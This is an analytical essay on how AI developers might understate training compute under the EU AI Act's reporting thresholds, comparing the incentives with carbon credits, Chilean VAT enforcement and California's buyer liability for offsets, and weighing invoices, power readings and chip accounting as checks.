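Developers can also lower their figure by choosing training methods that the rules don't fully count. Epoch AI gives several examples in an essay written with staff of Google DeepMind, a developer subject to these rules. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger model, Behemoth. Under the Commission's guidelines, the larger model's training doesn't count towards the smaller models' totals.

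Using distillation to lower a reported compute figure resembles a carbon developer's choice among approved methodologies, but that choice was nearly free, while distillation requires a large model that is expensive to train. Erben and colleagues cite a rough cost of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, an AI developer would spend about $35 million training a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model for a smaller one to imitate, probably far more than it would save on compliance. Developers mostly use distillation because small models are cheaper and faster to run, and the lower compute figure is a by-product.

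A developer could understate its compute by leaving out the generation of synthetic data. According to Epoch AI, generating such data accounted for about 25% of the pre-training compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. If a developer trained a model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used another quarter of that to generate private synthetic data, the correct total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵. It could report only the training compute, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, and call the omission a misunderstanding if anyone noticed.

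### When does misreporting pay?

Suppose that complying with the extra duties costs a developer C. If it reports a figure below the line and nobody finds out, it saves C. If the Commission finds out, which happens with probability p, the developer pays a fine F and has to comply after all. Its expected cost from misreporting is therefore p × (F + C), compared with C for honesty, and misreporting pays when

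p < C / (F + C)

Suppose compliance costs €2 million and the fine is €15 million, the maximum for any company with annual turnover of up to €500 million. The break-even chance of being caught is 2/17, or about 12%. If the developer thinks its chance is lower, honesty costs more. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

| Developer | Compliance cost (C) | Fine (F) | Misreporting pays if the chance of detection is below |
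|---|---|---|---|
| Small, maximum fine | €2 million | €15 million | 12% |
| Small, a tenth of the maximum | €2 million | €1.5 million | 57% |
| €10 billion turnover, maximum fine | €2 million | €300 million | 0.7% |
| €10 billion turnover, costly delay to a launch | €50 million | €300 million | 14% |

The third row suggests that a large company would be foolish to lie to save €2 million, but when the duties delay a valuable product, as in the fourth row, it has about as much reason to lie as the small company.

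The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but that chance depends on the size of the lie. It is hard to prove that an understatement within the Commission's 30% margin is deliberate, so the chance of a fine could easily be below 12%. Larger lies are riskier because more employees would have to keep quiet. The Commission can interview staff during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

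It also ignores what the Commission can do without proving a lie. The text of Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, lets the Commission designate a model that poses systemic risks even if nobody notified it. The developer then has to comply anyway, perhaps without a fine. If an undetected misreporter faces a probability d of being designated in this way, it expects to save only C × (1 − d), and the condition becomes

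p < C(1 − d) / (F + C(1 − d))

With the original figures and an even chance of designation, the break-even point falls from 12% to about 6%.

A developer that honestly reports a model above the compute threshold can still contest the classification under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The more likely the challenge is to succeed, the less the developer would gain from hiding the model.

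The formula leaves out several costs of misreporting. An order to withdraw the model could cost far more than the fine, a misleading answer to a later request could bring a second fine, and customers may leave a supplier caught lying about safety rules. Misreporting could also be more profitable than the formula suggests, because a developer might save C on every new model, while any fine would come years later. Some companies will obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, and others will dislike a small risk of disaster more than the formula assumes.

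### How many models does the line affect?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above each threshold. It projects how much compute developers will use for training and divides it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. The table gives the paper's median forecasts of the cumulative total, with 90% ranges in brackets.

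| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025, about 30 known models were above the lower threshold and two were above the higher one. Epoch AI's list, which extends to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models, and it names another 22 that were probably, but not certainly, below the lower threshold. These counts are consistent with the forecast for the end of 2025, but they are too old to test the one for 2026.

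Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so they don't independently confirm each other. The database contains only models that are notable in some way, so it probably misses some smaller ones. The AI Act could also cover fewer models than either forecast predicts, since some developers don't offer their models in Europe.

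Most models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold are too far above it for a modest understatement to bring their reported compute below it. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP during 2026, about 17 of them above 10²⁶, which leaves about 15 in between. They assign about ten times as much total compute to models that are ten times larger, so each tenfold range contains roughly the same number of models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. One or two new models a year would then fall between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where a 30% understatement could put them below the threshold, and four or five would fall between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵.

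This calculation is rough, but Epoch AI's list gives a similar result, with nine models between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years. So only a few developers a year would gain much from a small lie about compute, whereas every carbon project could earn more from an inflated baseline.

Moving the compute threshold would change which developers could gain from a wrong figure. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developers near the new threshold would include some of the largest companies. These companies would face larger maximum fines, but they might also lose more from a delayed launch.

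### Everyone else

Cloud providers charge for chip time, and their bills don't depend on what a customer tells the Commission. Verra, by contrast, collected its levy on every excess credit. But a provider could lose a valuable customer by volunteering information about it, and Erben and colleagues expect some providers to resist checks that would compromise confidentiality. They also point out that the cloud provider and the developer can belong to the same company, as with Google, and then share the same interests.

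Chip sellers such as Nvidia are paid for their chips, however much compute their customers later use or report. They might prefer lighter regulation if it encouraged larger training runs, but a €2 million compliance bill is unlikely to change an order for thousands of chips.

A business that builds a product on an AI model needs the model to work, unlike the buyer of a carbon credit, who needed only a certificate. A false compute figure doesn't make the model better or cheaper to use. If anything, the business would prefer the truth, because the extra duties include safety testing and because its own product could fail if the Commission withdrew the model. The Commission has opened a channel for such businesses to report suspected violations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These businesses rarely have any way of knowing how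 much compute a supplier used, and most have little reason to find out.

Rival developers have the clearest reason to object to an understated figure. A company that has paid for risk assessments and delayed a launch is at a disadvantage to a competitor that avoided both by underreporting its compute. Rivals also understand the technology well enough to judge whether a claim is plausible. Their complaints would need independent checking, since a company gains from an investigation of its competitor whether or not the suspicion is justified. But a developer that expects to be near a threshold itself may prefer not to encourage strict inspections.

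Commission officials have no motive to want a false compute figure, but they may not look very hard for one. The Commission gains no revenue from keeping a model below the threshold, so it is more disinterested than a carbon registry, and it would be embarrassed if an undeclared model caused serious harm. But every model above the threshold means more work for a small office. The Financial Express reports that the EU has added 38 staff to the AI Office, while the medians above imply about 32 more models over the threshold in 2026 alone. Pursuing a large American company could also worsen a diplomatic relationship that Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes as already tense.

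### Disputed figures

The legal record is too short to show how often developers misreport. Notifications are confidential, so a false figure might stay secret even if officials suspected it, and a lack of public cases would not be evidence of honesty. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures without creating an independent technical way to check them.

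Comparing a model's test scores with its stated compute can raise suspicions about the figure, but it seldom settles them. When Epoch AI tested its score-based method on models whose compute it could calculate directly, some of the estimates differed greatly from the direct calculations.

| Model | Calculated from training details (FLOP) | Estimated from test scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
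| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

For the last two models, from Meta and Alibaba, the direct calculation is below the European threshold and the estimate from test scores is above it. Epoch AI treats the direct figures as correct and the gaps as errors in its method, which is reasonable, because some developers get better results from the same compute. But the table would look much the same if a developer had lied about its training data, so a suspicious official might conclude that Meta and Alibaba had understated theirs.

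The best-known argument over a developer's hardware concerns DeepSeek. The Chinese company said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the US restricted sales of more powerful chips in October 2022. It put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In early 2025, American critics alleged that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, possibly including H100s that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to China.

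The two claims can both be true. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 for one training run, and the cost of that run is only a small part of what it spends on hardware and research. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the size formula. Anyone can check the parameters because DeepSeek released the model. V3 would reach the European threshold only if the true number of tokens were about three times the stated one.

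The AI Act gave DeepSeek little reason to misstate its compute, because the Act's duties did not yet apply. Export controls create a separate motive, because they restrict which chips a company may have rather than how many operations it performs. A developer with smuggled chips and whoever supplied them would both want to hide the chips, even if the developer's model were far below any compute threshold. The developer would then have to change the chip count or the training time in its compute report to keep its account consistent. Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify who uses a chip after it is sold.

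DeepSeek's critics also had interests. A cheap Chinese model was awkward for American developers that were raising billions of dollars for data centres, and evidence of smuggling would have helped those who wanted stricter controls. These interests don't establish whether the allegations were true, but they do mean that an authority reading a compute report can't assume the threshold in its own law is the only reason to falsify it.

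### Inflated credits or under-stated pollution?

For the AI developers with the most to gain, under-reported pollution is a better comparison than carbon credits. A factory and an AI developer both want a low number, and both care mainly about whether it falls below a legal limit. Both also report something that physically happened, whereas carbon credits depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. In Gujarat, these incentives produced a cluster of pollution readings just below the limit.

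A similar cluster of compute figures just below 10²⁵ FLOP would be a warning sign, but harder to interpret. Developers can lawfully plan a training run to stay below the threshold, and the Commission doesn't automatically receive figures below it. With perhaps four or five models a year close to the threshold, a pattern could also take a long time to emerge.

The likely harm also differs from that in Gujarat, where the dirtiest factories had a strong reason to hide how far they exceeded the pollution limit. AI developers are most likely to gain from small lies about models just over the compute threshold, which differ little from models just below it. Hiding one of the largest models would matter much more, but it would require a far bigger lie, and the developer would have to explain why the model performed so well.

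Compute reports still resemble carbon credits in one important way: few of the people who deal with an AI developer lose money when its compute figure is wrong. Its customers get the same model and its cloud provider gets the same payment. Its rivals may lose money, but they can't see the report.

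## Which compute records are kept by someone with an opposing interest?

An AI developer's suppliers lose nothing if the developer gives the Commission a false compute figure, but they would lose money if the developer's bills were wrong. A cloud provider that recorded too few hours of chip time would go unpaid for the rest, and the developer would dispute an invoice that listed too many. These billing records exist whether or not a regulator asks for them, so a developer that understates its compute risks contradicting its suppliers' records.

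Tax authorities have used records of this kind for decades, and economists have tested how well they work.

### Why a second record helps

Under a value added tax (VAT), a business pays tax on its sales and deducts the tax on its purchases. Suppose a mill in Chile, where the rate is 19%, sells a bakery flour worth 1,000,000 pesos. If the mill writes the receipt for 600,000, it saves 76,000 pesos in tax, but the bakery loses 76,000 pesos in deductions. The bakery would prefer a receipt for more than it paid. Agreeing on a false figure only moves money from one firm to the other, and if each records the figure it prefers, their books disagree.

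The arrangement fails when the bakery sells bread to customers at its counter, who have no tax to deduct and no need for a receipt. The bakery can leave those sales out of its books without anyone's help.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested this with the Chilean tax authority. The authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms to say it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,600 firms received no letter. The letter raised the median VAT payment by 7.6% over the next four months. A letter about new features on the authority's website had no such effect, so the firms were evidently responding to the threat of an audit.

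The letter mainly affected declared sales to consumers. Among 133,156 firms that sold to both consumers and businesses, it raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that declared more consumer sales than a year earlier. The share that declared more sales to other businesses rose by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. An audit exposes a hidden sale more easily when the buyer has a record of it, so if firms had been hiding equal amounts of both, the letter should have affected business sales more. Pomeranz concludes that firms had been hiding less of their sales to businesses. Because the two kinds of sale may differ in other ways, she ran a second experiment.

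The tax authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned half of them that an audit was coming. Among the warned firms' suppliers, the share paying more VAT than a year earlier rose by 4.3 percentage points. The warned firms' customers showed no significant change in their payments. Opposing interests would produce this pattern, because a firm that expects an audit wants proper receipts for its purchases, and those receipts force its suppliers to declare the sales. The authority audited only 27% of the 5,600 firms, partly because of a large earthquake, but the warned and unwarned firms it audited were similar in most respects.

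In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied income tax evasion in a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them, which let the researchers compare evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported with evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported. According to Pomeranz's summary, evasion was generally low, except on the small fraction of income that no third party had reported to the government. Letters threatening an audit had an effect of about 0.5% in Denmark, compared with 1.9% among Chile's smallest firms. Danish taxpayers may have had less income they could still hide, but the two groups differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison.

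A third party's record can be useful even if the third party wouldn't lose from a false figure. An employer that deducts wages as a business cost has reason to record them in full. A bank has little stake in its customer's tax bill, but it keeps accurate accounts for its own purposes and gains nothing from helping the customer hide income.

A second record is also not enough by itself. Pomeranz says VAT is misleadingly often called "self-enforcing", because the system works only if firms believe that somebody might compare the books. Most Chilean firms did not send their records to the tax authority, which saw them only during an audit. Official estimates of VAT evasion in Chile since 1990 have ranged from 12% to 27%.

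### What a training run leaves behind

Training a large AI model leaves at least four kinds of record.

| Record | Who keeps it | Which way they would err | How closely it limits the FLOP count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs | The developer | Low, if the model is near a threshold | Closely, if the logs are genuine |
| Cloud invoices | The cloud provider and the developer | Provider high, developer low | Sets an upper limit; the true figure is typically 20–60% of it |
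| Electricity bills | The utility and the data centre's operator | Utility high, operator low | Loosely, because a bill may cover a whole building |
| Chip purchases | The seller and the buyer | Seller high, buyer low | Very loosely, because chips work for years on many tasks |

Cluster logs are the most informative record, and the only one without a second party. They list which chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used. Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is so expensive. A company that reports a false total therefore probably still has an accurate one, and would have to alter or withhold its logs to hide it.

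Some of a company's employees would know if it misreported its compute. In Chile, larger firms responded less to the tax warning letters, which fits the theory that evasion is harder to hide from a large staff. But Pomeranz's figures suggest that almost two thirds of the difference could arise because small firms sell more to consumers, so this is weak evidence that employees deter misreporting.

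Inspecting the logs is also awkward, because hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a complete log for each chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead. That is sensible if the developer is honest, but three or four averages are much easier to falsify than 100,000 logs.

### What an invoice can prove

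The dishonest developer in the earlier example trained its model on 4,000 chips for 80 days but reported only 60 days. It also understated the number of training tokens so that its two compute estimates agreed.

Suppose the Commission also has the cloud provider's invoice, which lists 80 days. The developer then has to explain why its report leaves out 1.92 million hours of chip time.

The developer might have an innocent explanation, since the Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments and tests of the finished model. It might also correct the training time to 80 days but keep the false token count. The figures would then imply that the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed, when they actually ran at 43%. Both are ordinary values for training a language model. The invoice shows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but only the developer knows what share of their peak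 speed they reached.

It is therefore easier to prove from an invoice that a developer stayed below a compute threshold than that it crossed one. Even at full speed, the 4,000 chips would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. If the developer rented nothing else and had no chips of its own, a bill for four weeks would prove that it stayed below the threshold, whatever its utilisation. If the chips worked with 8-bit numbers, the bill would prove this only if it covered no more than about two weeks.

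Cloud providers know more than they put on a bill. According to Erben and colleagues, they already collect much of the data needed to recognise a large training run. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network and uses them for long enough is probably training a large model. A provider can also measure the traffic between chips, which gives a better estimate than rental time alone. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of a single training run, because the customer may have used some of the capacity for other work.

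These records also have the advantage of revealing little about the model. To check an estimate based on the model's size, an inspector has to see its architecture and the amount of training data, which developers guard closely. Hours of chip time are less sensitive. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, even though it cannot distinguish between training techniques.

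The provider's copy is harder to get. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and no single provider has the total when a developer splits its work among several. But the Commission can demand documents from the developer, which has its own copies of the invoices. A developer that supplied a forged invoice would risk someone asking the provider for the original, much as a Chilean firm that understates a sale risks someone checking the buyer's books.

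Cloud invoices are weaker than VAT receipts in one respect. The bakery wants the full price to appear in the tax records because its deduction depends on it. The cloud provider wants the full amount on the invoice, so it has a reason to keep an accurate record, but it has no reason to volunteer that record to the Commission. It might even agree to describe a training run as something else, since the wording of a bill doesn't affect its income. It would be less willing to reduce the number of hours, because it would either lose income or have to explain to its own accountants why the payment didn't match the bill.

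### When the developer owns the data centre

An invoice is a check only if the buyer and seller are separate companies. Google develops AI models and also runs one of the largest clouds. When it trains a model in its own data centres, there is no outside customer to dispute the hours, or outside supplier to go unpaid if too few are recorded. Google may well charge the cost to an internal budget, but it controls both sides of that entry and could lose from a truthful report. Erben and colleagues therefore regard data from cloud providers as less valuable when the provider and the developer are closely integrated or part of the same company.

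Cloud providers that own part of a developer are harder to judge. Microsoft and Amazon, which run the other two clouds that Erben and colleagues name, have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Each still wants payment for its chip time, so its invoices should be accurate. But an investor also profits when the developer avoids a costly delay, and may be less willing than an ordinary supplier to help an inspector.

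Other developers have built their own clusters. In July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But the smaller developers whose models are near the European threshold are probably more likely to rent, so invoices from an outside company should often exist where they would be most useful. One exception is Huawei, which has a model close to 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch AI's list but designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud.

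### Reading compute from electricity

Even a developer that owns its data centre usually buys electricity from a utility, which loses revenue if the meter reads low. The developer overpays if the meter reads high, so both have reason to keep it accurate.

If each of the 4,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster would use about 8,100 megawatt-hours in 60 days and 10,800 in 80 days. The bill would show the difference if the cluster had its own meter, but if it shared one with 36,000 similar chips, the extra 2,700 megawatt-hours would be only about 2.5% of the total, and a change in someone else's workload could easily hide it.

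To use energy as an independent check, the Commission would need the utility's bill or readings from a meter the developer does not control, not just the figure in the developer's documentation. Erben and colleagues add that the readings would have to be detailed enough to pick out the training run.

Electricity readings could also supply the number that an invoice lacks. Chips generally draw more power when they work harder, so a power reading gives some indication of utilisation as well as running time. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher tried to estimate FLOP this way on a machine with two Nvidia V100 chips, a model several generations old. The method used the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them, without access to the program they were running.

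The researcher ran 88 imitation training jobs of different shapes, fitted the estimator to two thirds of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. A simple formula that used only power had a median error of 12.9%. Adding the other two signals to the formula raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three signals had the lowest median error, 10.4%. The error rose when the researcher tried to mislead the estimator.

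An estimate with an error of around 10% would be enough to cast doubt on the developer's report in the example, which was 25% below the true figure. It would not help if a developer trained a model with 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9.9 × 10²⁴, a gap of 6%.

The result may not carry over to a real data centre. The test ran two old chips on random tokens for a short time, whereas training a commercial model takes thousands of new chips and months of work. The readings also came from sensors on the chips, and an authority would want a meter controlled by someone else.

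Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose power meters and other sensors that both sides of an agreement would vet. Their working paper, written for the research organisation RAND, has not had formal peer review. Inspectors would use the sensor readings to estimate how much computing a site had done, then check whether the declared jobs added up to that total. This would require tamper-proof enclosures for the servers and a reliable way to predict how much power a given job should draw. Baker and colleagues expect a determined cheat could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

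### Accounting for every chip

Records of chip purchases are the least informative about any one model. The 4,000 chips in the example could perform 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at full speed, more than 12 times the European threshold. Proof that a developer bought them would show that it could have trained a reportable model, but not that it did. The argument over DeepSeek's chips had the same problem.

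Purchase records are more useful for finding developers that have declared nothing. Relatively few companies own enough chips to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an authority with a list of them would know whom to question. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so they can be counted at a few points. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, which makes the size of any single building less informative.

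Once the authority knows how many chips there are, it can ask what they were all doing, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips like those in the example has 21.6 million hours of chip time in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 4.6 million hours at 60% utilisation, and more if the chips are less efficient. If the operator can account for 18 million of the 21.6 million hours with jobs an inspector can confirm, the remaining 3.6 million are too few to hide such a run at that site.

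Under this method, a dishonest developer cannot hide a job just by leaving it out of the report, because its hours would remain unexplained. The developer has to invent other jobs to fill those hours. If the developer attributes them to other customers, who each have their own invoices, those customers would have to cooperate too. A data centre that serves only its owner has no outside customers, so the inspector would have to confirm the jobs directly, perhaps by rerunning samples of them.

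Scher and Thiergart caution that most of the methods they review need years of research. They doubt that inspectors could easily tell one kind of job from another from power readings alone, though temporary access to the code would help. Like Baker and colleagues, they were designing checks on rival governments, which can spend heavily on deception and may refuse to admit inspectors. The Commission is dealing with companies that want to keep selling in Europe, and it can fine them for misleading answers, so simpler checks might be enough.

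### No receipt for a baseline

Carbon credits are also well documented, from the registry's serial numbers to the buyer's record of the purchase. In the forest example at the start, these records would all show the same inflated number of credits because they all copy the same calculation. None of them is separate evidence of what would have happened to the forest without the project.

When a developer trains a model, suppliers deliver the chips and electricity and bill for both. Nobody can keep a similar record of the trees that loggers would have felled without a carbon project, because that felling is hypothetical. The nearest equivalent is a document written earlier for another purpose, such as a logging contract that the landowner signed before thinking of carbon credits. The timber company would want the quantity of wood in the contract to be right. But the contract records only what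 the owner planned at the time, and the owner might have cancelled it anyway.

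## What has been tried to make someone in a credit market care about accuracy?

Registries usually respond to a scandal by revising their methods, as Verra did for forests. A few measures instead change who gains or loses when a number is wrong. The best documented is California's rule that companies must replace any bad credits they have used.

### Buyer liability in California

California caps greenhouse gas emissions by issuing a limited number of allowances, each permitting one tonne. Refineries, power companies and other large emitters must hand in enough allowances to cover their emissions. They can instead cover a small share, originally up to 8%, with carbon credits from approved projects. These credits usually cost less than allowances.

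A refinery in California can't easily leave, but elsewhere a registry that discovers excess credits usually pursues a seller who may leave, as CGI did with Kariba. Ostfeld describes a similar case involving the Chinese rice projects. Shell had taken full responsibility for some of them under Verra's rules, but ended its agreement with the Chinese developer shortly after Verra ordered compensation.

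The regulation, which Justia reproduces, gives the California Air Resources Board (ARB) three grounds for invalidating a credit:

- The project overstated its reductions by more than 5%.
- The project broke an environmental, health or safety law while it was earning the credits.
- Another programme issued credits for the same reductions.

A company that has used an invalidated credit has six months to replace it with an allowance or a valid credit. Companies share the loss in proportion to the number of credits they used, so if ARB decides that a fifth of a project's credits were excess, a company that used 10,000 of them must replace 2,000. If the company has gone out of business, the project's operator must replace the credits.

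ARB normally has eight years to invalidate a credit, or three if a second auditing firm checks and approves the project. Forest owners were originally liable for their own credits, but Ecosystem Marketplace (2013) reported that ARB proposed moving the risk to buyers for consistency. The change applies to forest credits issued since July 2014.

Brokers, developers and businesses warned that buyer liability would freeze trading, according to International Business Times' *California Offset Frustration Continues*. Insurance Journal's *London Underwriter Becomes First to Insure California Carbon Credits* (2013) reported that a refiners' association said it could cripple the market. Neither happened. Companies used credits to meet about 4.5% of their obligations in 2013–2014 and 6.4% in 2015–2017, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *California's experience with buyer liability* (2020).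 The group favours buyer liability and wanted the international aviation scheme to adopt a similar rule.

### How buyers protected themselves

Traders began to sort credits by their risk of being invalidated. Climate Action Reserve's *Golden CCOs and Risk* (2013) defines a "CCO8" as a California Carbon Offset that the California Air Resources Board (ARB) can invalidate for eight years, and a "CCO3" as one it can invalidate for three. The seller of a "Golden CCO" promises to replace the credit if ARB invalidates it. In 2014 The Climate Trust put the extra cost of this guarantee at $0.80 to $1.10 per credit, or 8–11%.

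A seller's guarantee returns the risk to someone who may know the project well, but it is only as good as the seller's finances and the contract. Julian Richardson, chief executive of the London insurer Parhelion, called such guarantees "very inconsistent" in Ecosystem Marketplace's *CAR, Insurer Parhelion Join Forces To Cover California Offset Invalidation Risk*. In May 2013 his own firm launched insurance against invalidation as an alternative, partly to attract California's investor-owned utilities, which were not allowed to take on the risk themselves.

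Some evidence suggests that liability made buyers care about measurement. At first they favoured credits for destroying ozone-depleting substances, such as old refrigerants, because they trusted the figures. These projects leave relatively little room for error because an operator can weigh the gas that goes into an incinerator. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Despite Market Outcry, California Voids Some Carbon Offsets* calls this accuracy "a critical consideration", given that the California Air Resources Board (ARB) could make buyers replace bad credits. However, the article is a reporter's account of the market and doesn't compare these buyers with others who faced no liability.

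The discount for taking on this risk has since become very small. Derek Six (2025), of the carbon trading firm ClimeCo, listed prices for the end of 2025. Three-year credits cost only 10 to 15 cents more than eight-year ones, a difference of less than 1%. An ordinary eight-year credit cost $16.40 and an allowance $31.24. The table shows what a company would pay to cover one tonne at those prices, assuming it replaces an invalidated credit with an allowance.

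| The company buys | Cost if the credit stays valid | Cost if ARB invalidates it |
|---|---|---|
| An allowance | $31.24 | $31.24 |
| A credit | $16.40 | $47.64 |

The company would save money on average unless it expected ARB to invalidate nearly half its credits. It could save even more by replacing any invalidated credits with other cheap ones. The company would still prefer the safer of two credits at the same price, but the risk of having to replace a credit gives it little reason to buy an allowance instead of a doubtful credit.

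### What ARB invalidated

The California Air Resources Board's *Offset Credit Invalidation* lists six investigations since 2013, all of which concerned permits or environmental and safety rules rather than overstated reductions.

The first case concerned Clean Harbors, an incinerator in Arkansas that destroyed ozone-depleting substances, a source of credits buyers had considered reliable. In 2014 the California Air Resources Board froze more than half of the 8 million credits it had issued to date. Seven months later it invalidated 88,955 of them, although the violations were unrelated to the offsets themselves, according to Carbon Pulse's *California clears livestock methane project in latest offset probe*. Clean Harbors reportedly stopped generating credits for California, according to JD Supra.

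The other five investigations concerned dairy farms that earned credits by capturing methane from manure. Central Sands Dairy in Wisconsin had ammonia in its groundwater above the state's limit. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Determination* (2020) invalidated 4,896 of the 15,002 credits the farm had earned in a year, because they came from the weeks when the farm was breaking its water permit. Companies that had already used those credits had to replace them. The board's *Final Determination* (2023) invalidated all 13,040 credits from a later year, which no one had used. Both times, the board stated that the farm's emission reductions were "real, quantified, and verified".

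Project developers can lose money in these cases too. A developer in Wisconsin told ARB that the agency's initial view of how long a farm had broken the rules would cost more than $600,000, according to Carbon Pulse's *California initially foresaw substantially longer non-compliance period* (2021). The dispute was over the dates of the violation, not the number of tonnes.

By May 2020 ARB had invalidated 107,822 credits, which was 0.3% of the 35 million that the Environmental Defense Fund counted as subject to buyer liability and 0.06% of all credits ARB had issued. The Fund thinks invalidation is rare because California's methods are strict and buyers are careful. But invalidation would also be rare if the rule missed the most important errors, and the text of the regulation suggests it does.

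ARB checks whether a project overstated its reductions by recalculating them from the project's records with the approved method. If that method sets the baseline too high, the recalculation will repeat the mistake. ARB also can't invalidate old credits just because it has updated the method. In the forest example at the start, ARB would have found no overstatement if the approved method had produced the developer's baseline.

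California's rules let forest owners earn credits without changing how they managed their land. Buyers of these credits faced little risk from the 5% rule as long as the owner filled in the forms correctly.

ARB could extend liability to credits that followed a bad method, but buyers would then pay for a mistake in rules that ARB itself had approved. Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, asks whether buyers or the state can judge a credit's quality and deal with invalidation more cheaply. The state probably can when the problem is an inflated baseline, because it can change the method for every project at once.

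As another safeguard, California's ARB will remove one allowance from a later year's budget for each credit a company uses. Credits used to come on top of the cap, so they added to the total supply of permits and lowered the carbon price for every emitter, as CalEPA's *Carbon offsets* (2025) explains. The new rule applies to emissions from 2026, and the first removals are due in 2028, according to IETA (2025), a business association for emissions trading.

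A worthless credit will therefore no longer raise the total emissions allowed under the cap over time. Other emitters will lose when a company uses a credit, because they will have fewer allowances to buy. They will lose the same amount whether or not the credit is accurate, so they have reason to want fewer credits rather than more accurate ones.

### Fuel credits that buyers could check

Buyer liability is easier to justify when the buyer can check the goods. Federal rules require American refiners to collect credits that show how much renewable fuel has been made. In fraud cases that came to light in 2011 and 2012, producers had sold credits for fuel that did not exist. Refiners that had bought these credits in good faith still had to replace them. A voluntary quality assurance scheme followed, with independent auditors checking producers. Parhelion also began selling insurance against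 invalid credits, according to Biofuels Digest's *Managing LCFS credits and risk in uncertain times*.

A refiner that might have to pay for missing fuel has a reason to visit the producer's plant, and can learn a lot from the equipment, raw materials and delivery records. Nobody has to estimate how much fuel would have existed otherwise. The buyer of a forest credit could visit the forest too, but would learn little about the baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

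The new checks show that refiners took the risk seriously, but not how much fraud the checks prevented. Liability can also hurt honest small producers, because a refiner may find it cheaper to avoid small producers than to inspect them.

### Ratings and quality labels

In the voluntary market, where buyers have no such liability, firms such as Sylvera and BeZero sell ratings of individual projects to subscribers, so they depend less than auditors do on pleasing developers. A firm may lose subscribers if its ratings look unreliable, but it is hard to prove a rating wrong when nobody can observe the true baseline. Ratings can also conflict, as they did over Kariba.

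Delacote and colleagues argue that reputation and competition often fail to protect quality in markets of this kind. They point out that governments appoint agencies to assess whether medicines work, rather than leaving patients to judge. They would like public evaluations of carbon projects after the registry has issued credits, but they expect that giving an American agency power over the voluntary market would require an act of Congress.

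A rating can give developers a reason to be accurate only if better-rated credits sell for more, and for years they often didn't. The label from the standards body ICVCM does raise prices, but it applies to whole methods, so a developer can earn the premium by choosing an approved method and still gain by making generous assumptions within it. The approvals have also been controversial. Ostfeld reports that in November 2024 ICVCM approved three forest methods, two of them Verra's, and two members of its expert panel resigned.

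### Insurance

Insurers have also entered the voluntary market. An insurer that might have to pay for a bad credit has a reason to investigate it first. Oka, a start-up, says it has collected data on about 7,000 projects and 15 kinds of risk, from wildfire to fraud, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Are Working to Shore Up the $2 Billion Carbon Offset Market* (2024).

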